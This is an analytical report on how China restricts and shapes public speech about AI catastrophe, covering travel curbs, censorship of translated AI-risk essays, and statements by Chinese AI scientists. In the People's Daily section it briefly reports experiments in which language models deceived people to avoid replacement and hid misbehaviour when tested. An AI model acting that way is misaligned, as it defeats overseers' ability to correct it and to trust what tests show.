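Many state employees now need permission to go abroad, even for a holiday. *No passports, no study abroad* (New York Times, 2025) describes local authorities and employers collecting the passports of teachers, doctors and staff at state firms. Its reporters interviewed seven public employees, including a nurse who would have needed four layers of approval. One university in Inner Mongolia told staff not to give interviews or meet any "outside parties" without authorisation while abroad. Enforcement was uneven, and nurses at other hospitals in the same city still had their passports.

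Officials have extended similar controls to AI staff at private companies:

- In March 2025 they advised AI executives against travelling to the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*.
- By May 2026 agencies had told some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before any trip abroad. Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* (2026) notes that agencies were choosing people for their importance to the country, and not just for their rank or employer.
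- In some companies, top researchers had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek, as The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports.
- By late September 2026 the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval as well, even for short trips. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk, summarising a later Bloomberg report, adds that this was not a complete ban and that nobody knew how many families it covered.

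These accounts rest on anonymous sources, and Bloomberg got no answer from the industry ministry, Alibaba or DeepSeek. State Council Order 841, by contrast, is a public regulation that took effect on September 15, 2026. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets ministries bar a citizen from leaving the country for breaking technology export rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security. The article caps other exit bans at three years but sets no limit for this kind. Under Article 6, officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could affect national security.

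The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) point out in *841 号令深度解读* ("An in-depth reading of Order 841") that the order does not require everyone to apply before leaving. It also lets officials impose a ban on people who commit unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials can define such terms loosely, and that outsiders will learn what the terms mean only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

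Officials seem to want these controls mainly to keep technology and talent in China, but the controls also affect what people say. An engineer who can't easily attend a workshop in London will miss the unrecorded conversations there, and one who hopes to travel next year has a reason to avoid controversy.

### Posts, grants and honours

Party committees run Chinese universities alongside their presidents and have the final say on senior appointments. They also handle practical matters. At the University of Science and Technology of China, the Party committee's standing committee approved the rules on staff travel in October 2021. The education ministry issued guidelines in 2016 for judging academics partly by whether they follow the Party's narratives, according to Zhang, and threatened to punish teachers who tolerate "harmful ideas" in class.

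Times Higher Education describes two academics who suffered under this system. The authorities silenced Tan Song of Chongqing Normal University, who had researched the violent land reform of the 1950s. Shi Jiepeng reportedly lost a position in ancient Chinese at Beijing Normal University over unpatriotic comments on the social media platform Weibo.

The evidence on honours and grants is thinner. The Chinese Academy of Governance, which trained officials, publicly criticised a retired teacher for talking to foreign media and removed him as vice-chairman of a society, according to the South China Morning Post's *New chill falls over academic speech in China as retired teacher rapped*. He had no teaching post to lose, so the school took away an honour. The state pays for most university research and could punish a scientist by refusing a grant. But it is only an inference that this influences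 what people say about AI risk, because funders can reject a proposal for many reasons and seldom have to say why they did.

### Why vague rules silence more people

A vague rule can suppress more speech than a precise one, because people have to guess where the limit is and leave a margin for error. Suppose a scientist has 20 things to say about AI, each worth 2 points to her, and officials would punish exactly one of them with a penalty of 50 points. If the rule is precise, she drops that one and says the other 19. If she can't tell which one it is, each carries a 5% chance of punishment, or an expected loss of 2.5 points. That is more than the 2 points she would gain, so she says none of them.

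In *Amplifying Silence* (2012), a study of Chinese journalists and lawyers, the political scientists Rachel Stern and Jonathan Hassid estimated that imprisonment, violence and formal penalties affected far fewer than 1% of people in either profession. They attributed everyone else's caution to uncertainty about where the limits lay. Colleagues tried to work out the limits by telling one another stories about people who had got into trouble, and the rules they drew from these stories were often stricter than anything an official had ordered.

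For *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2020), Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 academics who study China, most of them based abroad. About 9% said that Chinese authorities had called them in for a talk during the previous ten years, but roughly 70% thought self-censorship was a concern in their field. Foreign academics can go home, so these figures can't be applied directly to scientists in Beijing. They do show that worry can spread well beyond the few people officials approach.

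Middle managers probably strengthen the effect. Dongshu Liu, who studies China's civil service, told The New York Times that many travel restrictions most likely came from mid-level officials, who were under growing scrutiny and wanted to avoid any possible trouble, rather than from a clear central order. A laboratory director who doesn't know Beijing's view of extinction risk can make the same cautious choice for a hundred researchers.

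Vagueness can also leave people some freedom. A 1981 code of conduct still forbids Party members from forming personal relations with foreigners, but Zhang notes that enforcing it would have made most academic cooperation of the past four decades impossible. Logogram argues that experts have considerable room to speak on a subject until the leadership settles its view. Xi's speech has removed much of the doubt about what can be said on loss of control, so scientists should now need to be less cautious on that subject. They still have to guess whether they may describe a Chinese company as reckless or call for a slower national programme.

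### What companies have to lose

Companies face a more definite rule under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which require them to file with the CAC before launch. The measures also require a security assessment for any public service that could influence opinion. They exempt models that a company uses only for research or internally. The CAC therefore steps in when a model is about to be released to the public. That timing makes sense for checking for forbidden text, but it is late for dealing with a system that might escape its developers during training.

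The content standard described earlier gives companies a concrete test to pass. A company whose chatbot produces the wrong sentence about Taiwan could miss a launch this month, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen and would also hit competitors. Even a founder who privately fears AI therefore has good commercial reasons to assign engineers to political content first. No filing rule penalises founders for discussing extinction, so they need not hide their fears, but they gain little by raising the subject.

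The state can also act against founders personally. The AI company Manus started in China and moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. According to reports cited by Bloomberg, Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase and barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China while it investigated. Although the dispute was about technology and ownership rather than speech, other founders will have noticed that moving the company abroad did not protect its founders from Beijing.

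### Officials and cleared texts

A scientist normally writes her own talk, even if someone else approves the trip. A spokesman like Guo Jiakun works from positions his ministry has already agreed, and a minister's speech passes through drafters and other departments. The strictest written rules apply at the top. Xi's "Eight-point Regulation" of December 2012 bars members of the Politburo from attending forums and seminars without the centre's approval, and from publishing books or individual speeches unless the centre arranges it.

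Lower-ranking officials must follow Party discipline, which since 2015 has banned "improper discussion" of the leadership's major policies. Many scientists are Party members and fall under the same ban, but a computer scientist who annoys a university can often find work at a company. An official who departs from the agreed text may lose the only career he has trained for, and he gains nothing by revealing his own worries about AI. He may also embarrass his government, because foreign diplomats will ask whether policy has changed.

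### An invitation to speak on extinction risk

Suppose a European conference invites a scientist at a Chinese state laboratory to give a talk called "Could AI cause human extinction?". No published record covers such a talk from invitation to delivery, but two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organisation, have put their travel paperwork online. Neither specialises in AI safety, so we are inferring that an AI laboratory would follow similar steps.

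She first decides whether to accept the invitation, and may ask the organisers for a blander title, such as "AI safety and global governance". This is the earliest point at which she can soften the talk, though this step is wholly inferred. Nobody has censored anything at this stage, and the organisers may never learn why she asked.

She also needs an invitation from a suitable source. The mapping academy's rules require it to come from a counterpart institution or a person of matching rank, and prohibit accepting one from a foreign embassy in China. A university should easily qualify, but a campaign group that wants to halt AI development might not. This is also an inference.

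The scientist then has to apply for the trip. The Xi'an Institute of Optics and Precision Mechanics gives its staff a model letter to the Academy's international cooperation bureau, with spaces for the inviter, the conference theme, the title of the talk and the trip's value to the institute's research. A form for students and postdocs at the Academy's Shenzhen institute also requires a daily schedule, and its worked example names the scholars the traveller plans to meet. The scientist therefore has to explain in writing how a talk about human extinction would help her laboratory. She would probably describe it as work on reliable AI, and may then adjust the slides to match (inferred).

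Several people must then sign. On the Xi'an institute's approval form, the head of her department signs first, followed by the secrecy office. The research office checks whether the trip was in the annual plan and is necessary, and whether the dates, country, route and group size follow the rules. Finance staff check the budget. The form has no box for political opinions and does not require the full text. A secrecy officer could still ask to see the slides, and a department head could suggest removing a sentence about Chinese laboratories, but both possibilities are inferences.

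If an agency has listed her as strategically important, she may need its permission too. Bloomberg documented this step for private companies and noted that prominent university researchers had faced travel restrictions for years. Nobody outside the system seems to know whether these agencies consider the subject of a talk. Border officers could still stop her at the airport under Order 841 for reasons she has not been told.

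Once on stage, a researcher can say what she likes, and no one can clear her answers to questions in advance. But she knows that a recording may reach her employer, and her university or laboratory may have told her not to give interviews. If asked about China's own AI race, she may answer by praising international cooperation (inferred).

Her institute can soften the message again when it reports on the talk after she returns. At the Xi'an institute, the department head, the research managers, the secrecy office and the institute's general office must all sign off on research news before it goes on the website. They could easily agree on a headline about "exchanging views on trustworthy AI", and the Chinese notice could then give quite a different impression of the talk from the foreign recording.

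Every approval in this example could be granted without anyone mentioning politics. Most of the softening happens when she guesses what the next person will think, and the paperwork doesn't record that.

### Punishment for unwelcome warnings

The best-known case comes from medicine. On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private WeChat group about patients with an illness like SARS. A few days later, police summoned him and made him sign a statement admitting that he had made false comments. He caught the disease, Covid-19, and died in February 2020. In March, an official inquiry found that the police had acted improperly, and the police withdrew their reprimand.

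In December 2024 the economist Gao Shanwen told an audience in Washington that China's true growth in recent years might have averaged about 2%, compared with the official figure of nearly 5%. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that Xi had ordered an investigation and that the authorities had barred Gao from speaking in public.

The authorities are not publicly known to have punished any Chinese scientist for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Logogram notes that Huang Tiejun signed the same 2023 pause letter as Zeng Yi, and Huang was still giving interviews about AI risk two years later. Scientists who warn about loss of control probably run less risk than economists who doubt the growth figures, because the scientists can quote the government in support, while the economists contradict it. But refused trips and quiet warnings from a superior seldom become public,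 and people under an exit ban may not know about it until they try to leave the country.

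## Is talk of AI catastrophe itself censored in China?

Chinese censors don't ban the subject of AI catastrophe. In 2026, Party newspapers, news portals and WeChat accounts carried warnings that AI could wipe out humanity. But writers and editors do remove parts of the argument, mostly passages that name the Communist Party as a danger.

### Fang Shimin's claim

The science writer Fang Shimin, who emigrated from China and is best known for exposing academic fraud, thinks the restrictions go much further. In an October 2026 Substack post, *中国人工智能大跃进的智障逻辑* ("The moronic logic of China's AI Great Leap Forward"), he described the American argument about AI and extinction. He wrote that such a discussion would not arise in China and could not be allowed there (Fang, 2026).

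Fang argues that it would not arise because people at every level want to move fast, partly to make money and partly from a patriotic wish to overtake the United States. He mocks a vice-dean of Peking University's AI school who told a conference that China was sure to win within three to five years and counted central leadership among its advantages. Speeches like this show enthusiasm but don't establish that anyone forbids the opposite view.

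Polls also suggest that enthusiasm explains part of the difference. *China's Last Bus*, published in Asterisk, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. A public that likes AI would probably argue less about extinction even without censors. The article cautions, however, that optimism and fear can look the same from outside in a population that lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s.

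Fang is complaining about the censorship of an opinion that isn't his own. In *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How great will the dangers of AI really be?"), posted two days earlier, he dismissed extinction as the fear of people who have read too much science fiction. But he thinks a serious loss-of-control disaster is increasingly likely, because companies want models to improve themselves without human intervention.

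If by "such a discussion" he means published argument about whether AI might kill everyone, China already has it. But he may mean people publicly pressing their own government to change course, since his account of the American discussion includes politicians who want AI brought under control and a governor who wants a kill switch. In that case, he is probably right that China wouldn't permit it.

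### Western warnings in Chinese

The most systematic evidence against Fang is the AI Frontiers study of May 2026, done during a fellowship with the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its author looked for mainland coverage of four essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years: "AI 2027"; Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"; "Situational Awareness", by the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner; and "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

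| Essay | Central argument | Chinese pieces | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | The United States should keep its lead through an AI "Manhattan Project" | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | The United States and China race towards superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
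| "The Adolescence of Technology" | Powerful AI brings grave risks that people can defend against | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the 61 pieces had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where threads on "AI 2027" drew nearly 200,000 views and threads on Amodei's essay nearly 280,000. One user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front has already gone over a cliff. The Paper, a state media outlet, picked up both essays, which suggests its editors didn't think the subject was off limits.

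The 85% of pieces that the fellow classed as neutral took no position on the essay, so they don't show that the writers agreed with it.

China itself was a more sensitive subject. Overall, 43% of the pieces mentioned its competition with the United States, but the share was 60% for pieces on "AI 2027" and 18% for those on Amodei's essay, probably because "AI 2027" is a story about a race between the two countries and is hard to retell without China. The WeChat account AI Era still left China out of its shortened timeline. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a financial outlet, published the near-complete translation of Amodei's essay that dropped the paragraph naming the Party as a threat.

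### Why the author suspects self-censorship

The fellow blamed writers and editors for most of these cuts. The best evidence for this is that some Chinese pieces kept the passages on China. A state order to remove them would probably have led to more uniform cuts.

The free availability of the originals is weaker evidence. Censors may tolerate a long English essay that few people in China will read and still object to the same paragraph in Chinese. Platforms could also have warned some editors privately, and such instructions seldom become public. Some omissions may only reflect readers' greater interest in technology. Self-censorship is still the most likely explanation for the omission by Wall Street News, because its translation kept nearly everything else in a very long essay, so the paragraph was probably not cut to save space.

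A more basic weakness is that a sample of surviving articles can't include the ones that censors removed. Suppose Chinese writers published 100 pieces, of which 70 were neutral and 30 took a side, and censors then deleted 20 of the 30. A researcher would later find 80 pieces and classify 88% of them as neutral, although only 70% of the pieces originally published were.

Deletion could also distort the figure on rivalry. Some writers may have discussed China at length and had their articles deleted for it. If so, the 43% partly reflects censorship by platforms and overstates how much writers censored themselves. The sample also leaves out articles that people were too afraid to write.

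Surviving articles can still show that there is no blanket ban. If censors wanted to remove the idea that AI might escape human control, popular posts on the country's largest platforms would be the easiest targets. Selective deletion is harder to rule out, because to measure it someone would have to save posts as they appeared and check later which were gone.

### What Party newspapers printed

The Party's press is better evidence of what is permitted, because its editors are expected to know what is allowed. On January 9, 2026, the People's Daily published the dialogue between Zeng Yi and Peng Fei, one of the paper's commentators, on page 7. Peng began by asking why so many scientists and public figures had signed the October 2025 international statement calling for a halt to work on superintelligence.

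Zeng answered that, in experiments, leading language models had used deception to protect themselves when they faced replacement, and had hidden improper behaviour when they detected a test. When Peng suggested that people had always learned to manage new technologies, Zeng replied that this one might have a mind of its own. He named failed alignment and loss of control as the core risks, and said that a system whose goals differed slightly from human values could cause a catastrophe once its abilities magnified the difference. He also doubted that the usual training method, in which people rate a model's answers, would work on a superintelligence.

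Zeng ended by saying it would be better to slow down slightly and lay firm foundations for safety than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. Official texts generally don't favour going slower, so this is an exception, and a Chinese scientist could now quote it. But Zeng was talking about superintelligence, not AI in general. The Chinese text also says that "developed countries" with advanced technology have a particular duty to prevent reckless development, and China does not usually count itself as a developed country. Peng had just accused some developed countries of flooring the accelerator.

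China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran excerpts in English five weeks later and gave foreign readers a slightly different message. Its headline continued "Better slow than sorry". The editors removed Peng's questions and the experiments on deceptive models, and they translated the phrase about developed countries as "countries with advanced AI technologies", which would include China. The English version therefore suggests more willingness to restrain China and gives less reason to be afraid. Ordinary editing could explain both differences, but anyone who quotes only the English will misjudge what the Party newspaper published for readers in China.

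Party publications also print the opposite view. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), a set of essays in the theory magazine *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei (2026) called panic about machines replacing humans one of the misconceptions clouding public thinking. He argued that it could lead to strategic misjudgment if left uncorrected. He described AI as a tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own.

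Two months later *Qunzhong*, a Party journal in Jiangsu province, published *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* ("Answering the questions that AI development poses for our time") by Tang Shiqi (2026), dean of international studies at Peking University. Tang asked whether humans could avoid surrendering their place as rulers of the world. He thought relations between people and AI would be complicated and dangerous until people treated one another better. Editors published Zeng, Yang and Tang within the same eight months, which would be very unlikely if they had a fixed instruction on whether AI might become a rival to humanity.

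### Foreign warnings in September 2026

State media also republished American warnings. On September 10 the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the People's Daily, reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Guangming Online, the website of another central newspaper, carried the report under a headline about a "doomsday warning", according to Cowhig's translation. The Chinese journalists took the story from the American outlet Axios and kept its caveat that the researchers did not see an imminent threat.

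Chinese editors risk little by printing warnings by Americans about American companies, and such stories make the United States look reckless. The Global Times report is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese researcher could say the same about a Chinese laboratory. Zeng's remarks are stronger evidence, though he didn't name a Chinese company either. In July a headline on the news site Guancha had carried his warning that AI might cause human extinction.

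The discussion continued after the foreign ministry complained of "fear-mongering" on September 14. On September 16 the technology site IT之家 (ITHome) published *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* ("Several researchers say 'AI doom' is partly exaggerated"), which relayed a report by the American outlet Business Insider on sceptics from several countries. One of them, the computer scientist Eric Xing, said that generating a blueprint for a virus was entirely different from making one. The article also quoted a law professor's warning that doubts about extinction were no excuse for ignoring other harms.

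The next day the portal ifeng carried *别只问AI会不会毁灭人类* ("Don't just ask whether AI will destroy humanity"), by a commentator writing as Guanchao (2026). The essay opened with an estimate that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Guanchao noted that some people were using the figure to argue for slowing or stopping AI research, and accepted that others could reasonably debate whether the technology was moving too fast. Guanchao's own concern was that people would keep signing decisions that machines had in effect already made, and would lose the ability to refuse.

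Chinese writers could evidently still write about AI catastrophe after a ministry dismissed American proposals. The dismissal may have made sceptical views safer to publish, but two articles are too few to tell.

### Job losses and "negative emotions"

Censors focus much more on the public mood. Index on Censorship reports that in late 2025 the authorities ran a campaign against online content that polarises people, spreads panic, incites hostility or exaggerates negative feelings. They acted against three well-known influencers. One made videos about the cost of living, another advised students on which degrees pay best, and the third celebrated life as a bachelor. In February 2026 the CAC began another campaign for the Spring Festival holiday. *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) lists "malicious incitement of negative sentiments" among the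 campaign's targets.

An official could easily say that a prediction of human extinction "spreads panic". But none of the three influencers was punished for talking about AI, and there seems to be no public record of censors removing a post for predicting an AI catastrophe.

Job losses are a more sensitive AI subject because they are already happening and could lead to protests. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes a June 2024 letter in which a Wuhan taxi company accused technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. After a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, the argument became a top trending topic, so censors didn't suppress it at first. Sheehan also heard that drivers had staged a kind of strike by booking robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute, but he found no trace of this online. He thinks it may have been a rumour, or censors may have removed the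 evidence unusually thoroughly.

State media have since tried to calm people. Sheehan cites an article in the official Science and Technology Daily that asked companies not to exaggerate what AI can do and told platforms to stop promoting the idea that people who don't use it will be left behind. Its headline said anxiety about technology must be controllable, just like AI. According to The Next Web's *China's state-run Workers' Daily calls for a 'dam' to protect labour rights*, the government has reportedly warned employers not to cut jobs openly. The Manila Times' *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026) describes firms trying to adopt AI without visible dismissals that might threaten social stability.

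People can nevertheless discuss the subject. Energy Connects' *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* describes a series in the state-run Workers' Daily on protecting workers in the "AI wave". Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer, gave his name to the Associated Press for *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026). His employer had dismissed him and about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. The state seems to manage how loudly people voice worries about jobs, and to be more concerned about layoffs and protests than about the worries themselves.

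Extinction warnings probably attract less attention from censors because they name no local employer and give people no reason to protest outside an office. That could change if a Chinese model caused a serious accident, because critics would then be accusing a particular company. The Central Cyberspace Administration's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright" Special Campaign* (2026) ordered a two-month campaign against "malicious hyping" of information about businesses. No one is known to have used it against a warning about AI safety, but a cautious editor might consider it before reporting that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a model.

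### Where editors draw the line

Chinese censors readily allow the idea that machines might deceive people, escape control and kill everyone, which appears in the Party's main newspaper as well as on WeChat. They even allow the idea that someone could use AI to seize power, if the writer keeps it general. Wall Street News left Amodei's wider discussion of authoritarian misuse intact, and the outlet 硅星GenAI wrote about "misuse for seizing power" without saying who might do it. AI Frontiers found that a Chinese headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities" in its translation of Amodei's essay.

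Editors therefore mostly cut the parts of the argument that concern the Party. Amodei considers AI-enabled repression by the Chinese government one of the technology's great dangers, but readers of these Chinese versions would learn only that AI-enabled repression is a danger, not that he had China in mind. Some of the 61 pieces did discuss what the essays said about China. Still, the difference in treatment is large. Thousands of people read WeChat posts saying that AI might end the human race, while the private joke about immortality that Law describes never got through on the same app.

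## What have Chinese scientists said in public about catastrophic risk?

Several of China's best-known AI scientists have warned in public that AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity, and some did so years before Xi or the CAC took up the subject. They describe the danger in much the same way in Chinese and in English, but they are less consistent in how they talk about the Chinese government. Almost none of them argues that China should slow down alone, or that the Party's use of AI is dangerous.

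### Seven public records

Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and teaches at Peking University. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Zhang Bo, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan are at Tsinghua University. Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xue studies public policy. Zhou Zhihua researches machine learning at Nanjing University. Zeng Yi was at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2023 and held a chair at Renmin University by July 2026.

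| Date | Speaker | Audience and language | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Huang Tiejun | Chinese readers; Chinese | A machine "superbrain" is possible and will probably be good for humanity |
| 2018 | Zhou Zhihua | Chinese computer scientists; Chinese | Researchers should not try to build strong AI |
| 2021 | Huang, with six co-authors | Researchers; Chinese | AGI may become impossible to control |
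| 2022 | Zhang Bo | Internet conference in Wuzhen; Chinese | People have already lost control of rudimentary machines |
| July 2023 | Zeng Yi | UN Security Council; English | AI carries a risk of human extinction |
| July 2024 | Andrew Yao | World AI Conference, Shanghai; probably English | Humans will be "eliminated" if they do nothing |
| 2024 | Zhou Bowen | Conference in Shanghai; Chinese | Safety should advance as fast as capability |
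| February 2025 | Yao | Summit event in Paris; English report | AI brings risks, and countries should cooperate |
| June 2025 | Yao | Audience unclear; English report | Sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people |
| Mid-2025 | Huang | Interview; Chinese | Build stronger defences |
| April 2026 | Zeng and Xue | US senator's panel; English | Nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe (Zeng); safety needs cooperation (Xue) |
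| July 2026 | Zeng | World Peace Forum, Beijing; Chinese report | The risk of extinction is always present |
| July 2026 | Yao | Shanghai forum; Chinese report | Researchers must adapt to AI quickly |
| July 2026 | Xue | *People's Daily*; Chinese | Loss of control is the most worrying risk |

### Warnings that came before the official line

Huang wrote about the superbrain in 2015, six years before the science ministry's norms on human control appeared. According to Logogram, he saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that surpassed the human brain, and thought people would know by 2025 whether it could happen. He was mostly hopeful, and expected such a machine to be less narrow-minded than humanity, though he conceded that he might be too optimistic.

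Huang was more worried in a 2021 paper, apparently the one he wrote with Gao Wen. It traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an uncontrollable "consciousness", which seems to mean a system that evades human control. Logogram finds the remedies muddled. The paper proposes using evolutionary algorithms to give AI human values, then says this would be extremely difficult and that only copying a whole human brain would work.

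Zhou Zhihua had gone further in 2018, arguing in the China Computer Federation's magazine that serious researchers should not work on strong AI, roughly a machine with a mind like a person's, even if it were possible. He also thought that mainstream research wasn't heading there, so following his advice would have required little change.

In his 2022 speech, Zhang Bo said people had expected to lose control of robots only when robots became about as intelligent as humans, but had lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks behave unpredictably, not that one had escaped. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness".

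Yao's Shanghai speech came two months before the CAC published its first loss-of-control scenario. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes him calling AI a new species many times more powerful than humans and saying, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

The Party had no public position on catastrophic AI risk in 2015 or 2018, so the scientists' early statements don't show that they defied it. Speaking early doesn't seem to have hurt them. Xi has praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter, and Zeng moved to a named chair after three years of talking about extinction. But these scientists were listed because they are prominent, so the list would miss anyone who lost prominence by speaking out.

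### Huang's spear and Zhou's 45 degrees

Huang's advice has moved closer to the official position. In 2023 he signed the open letter asking laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for six months. Two years later an interviewer asked him whether advancing capability conflicted with advancing safety. Huang replied that one shouldn't blunt a spear because it is too sharp, but should build stronger shields. (The Chinese word for "contradiction" combines the characters for spear and shield.)

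By then the Party was pairing development with security in all its major texts on AI, so Huang may have been speaking cautiously. But he didn't disown the letter, and in the same interview he credited it with delaying GPT-5, a claim Logogram calls implausible. Many Western technologists share his preference for faster defences over slower research. The academy he chairs has produced relatively little safety research, which is a better reason to doubt his commitment.

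Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should improve at the same rate, so that plotting one against the other gives a line at 45 degrees. Zhou often points out that work on safety lags behind. His rule doesn't specify whether to speed up safety or slow down capability, which makes it easy to reconcile with the phrase "coordinate development and security". It may be partly based on a similar graph that METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, had published shortly before Zhou's speech.

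Zhou's laboratory repeats the slogan, but it also has what Logogram considers one of the largest and best clusters of AI safety research in China, including much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. The laboratory promotes a model, SafeWork-R1, as safe by design, but Logogram sees no fundamental difference between the model's training and that of other leading models.

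### Do they say the same thing in both languages?

Zeng Yi's 2023 briefing to the Security Council can be compared closely with his remarks in Beijing three years later. *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, contains the full text of the briefing. The news site Guancha reported the Beijing remarks.

| Point | Security Council, July 2023 (English) | World Peace Forum, July 2026 (translated from Chinese) |
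|---|---|---|
| Extinction | "the risk of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind will be present" | "the risk of AI replacing humans and causing human extinction has always existed" |
| Short-term reason | People can't yet stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses | The same |
| Long-term reason | People have given superintelligence no practical reason to protect them | Absent |
| Decisions | AI may assist people but must not decide for them | The same |
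| Remedy | A Security Council working group | Effective human control of every AI system |

The Chinese version is just as blunt about extinction, but it omits the argument about superintelligence. Ordinary editing is a better explanation for the omission than censorship, because the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, an English summary of the 2023 meeting, shortened Zeng's reasoning in the same way.

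Foreigners also attend the World Peace Forum, and Zeng may have spoken there in English, so the comparison mainly shows what a Chinese outlet was willing to print. His equally alarming exchange in the *People's Daily* that January is better evidence of what he tells readers in China.

Zeng made a similar case to Americans on Bernie Sanders's panel, which Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) dates to April 29. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe and no practical method for doing it. He added that a completely safe AI might be impossible, citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing on the limits of mathematical proof. The argument is loose, since those results don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular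 program is safe. He repeated the conclusion in Beijing two months later.

Zeng was also more hopeful in Washington than his warnings suggest. He told the panel that he didn't oppose powerful AI and that a "super altruistic" system might one day live alongside people. When Sanders asked what history teaches about existential crises, Zeng first described new Chinese rules on humanlike chatbots for children.

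Xue Lan sounded more alarmed at home than abroad. He told the Sanders panel that international efforts had been fragmented, and blamed geopolitics, slow rule-making and uncertainty about the risks. Three months later, in the *People's Daily* interview that Pekingnology translated, he divided the risks into misuse, loss of control and wider social effects. He called loss of control the most concerning and said it had already begun to emerge. He also raised the possibility that the most advanced models had entered a dangerous phase, and said more people in the industry were asking whether to press "the pause button".

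An interviewer asked Xue whether a pause could work. He didn't answer directly, but said that AI might begin improving itself without human engineers and that this stage had to be avoided.

If Chinese scholars were exaggerating their fears to persuade Americans to slow down, we would expect Xue to have been more alarming in Washington. But his remarks may also have differed because Xi's Shanghai speech, given between the two occasions, had made loss of control a safer subject, and because the interviewer asked different questions.

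The larger difference was in how Xue described his own government. He told Americans that China's regulatory system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". In the *People's Daily* he said that no other country was as proactive, and praised Xi's "vision and foresight" and the Party's ability to adapt. Such praise is routine in a Party newspaper and is weak evidence of what Xue thinks about AI.

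A single event is not enough to judge what Yao says about AI risk. In Paris in February 2025, he spoke mildly of "risks and challenges" and of a beautiful future, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). He was there to help launch an organisation that represents China. MIRI notes that four months later he was warning of "existential risks" and of models that would deceive people.

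In July 2026, under a headline about a famous academician sounding a warning, the magazine China Newsweek reported that Yao had told scientists AI would raise the standard for publishable research, and that even Tsinghua and MIT might fall behind if they adapted slowly. He did not mention loss of control. Politics is an unlikely reason, since Xi had called for measures against it at the same conference the day before. Yao was discussing the future of research with a quantum scientist, and the subject may not have come up.

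### Who signed the Western letters?

Chinese scientists have signed all three of the best-known Western statements on extreme AI risk, in small numbers.

| Statement | What it asked for | Chinese signatories named in reports |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the largest models | At least five, including Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treating extinction from AI as a global priority | Three at release: Zhang Yaqin, Zhan Xianyuan and Zeng |
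| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A halt to the development of superintelligence | At least five: Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xue Lan, Zeng and Zhang Peng |

The other three signatories of the pause letter, including Zhang Yizhe, an associate professor in Nanjing, and Zhao Yaxiong, who runs a software start-up, appear in the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. One signed because they thought AI was advancing so fast that people had only a couple of years left, and another because they hoped for a better system to coordinate the big companies' work on language models.

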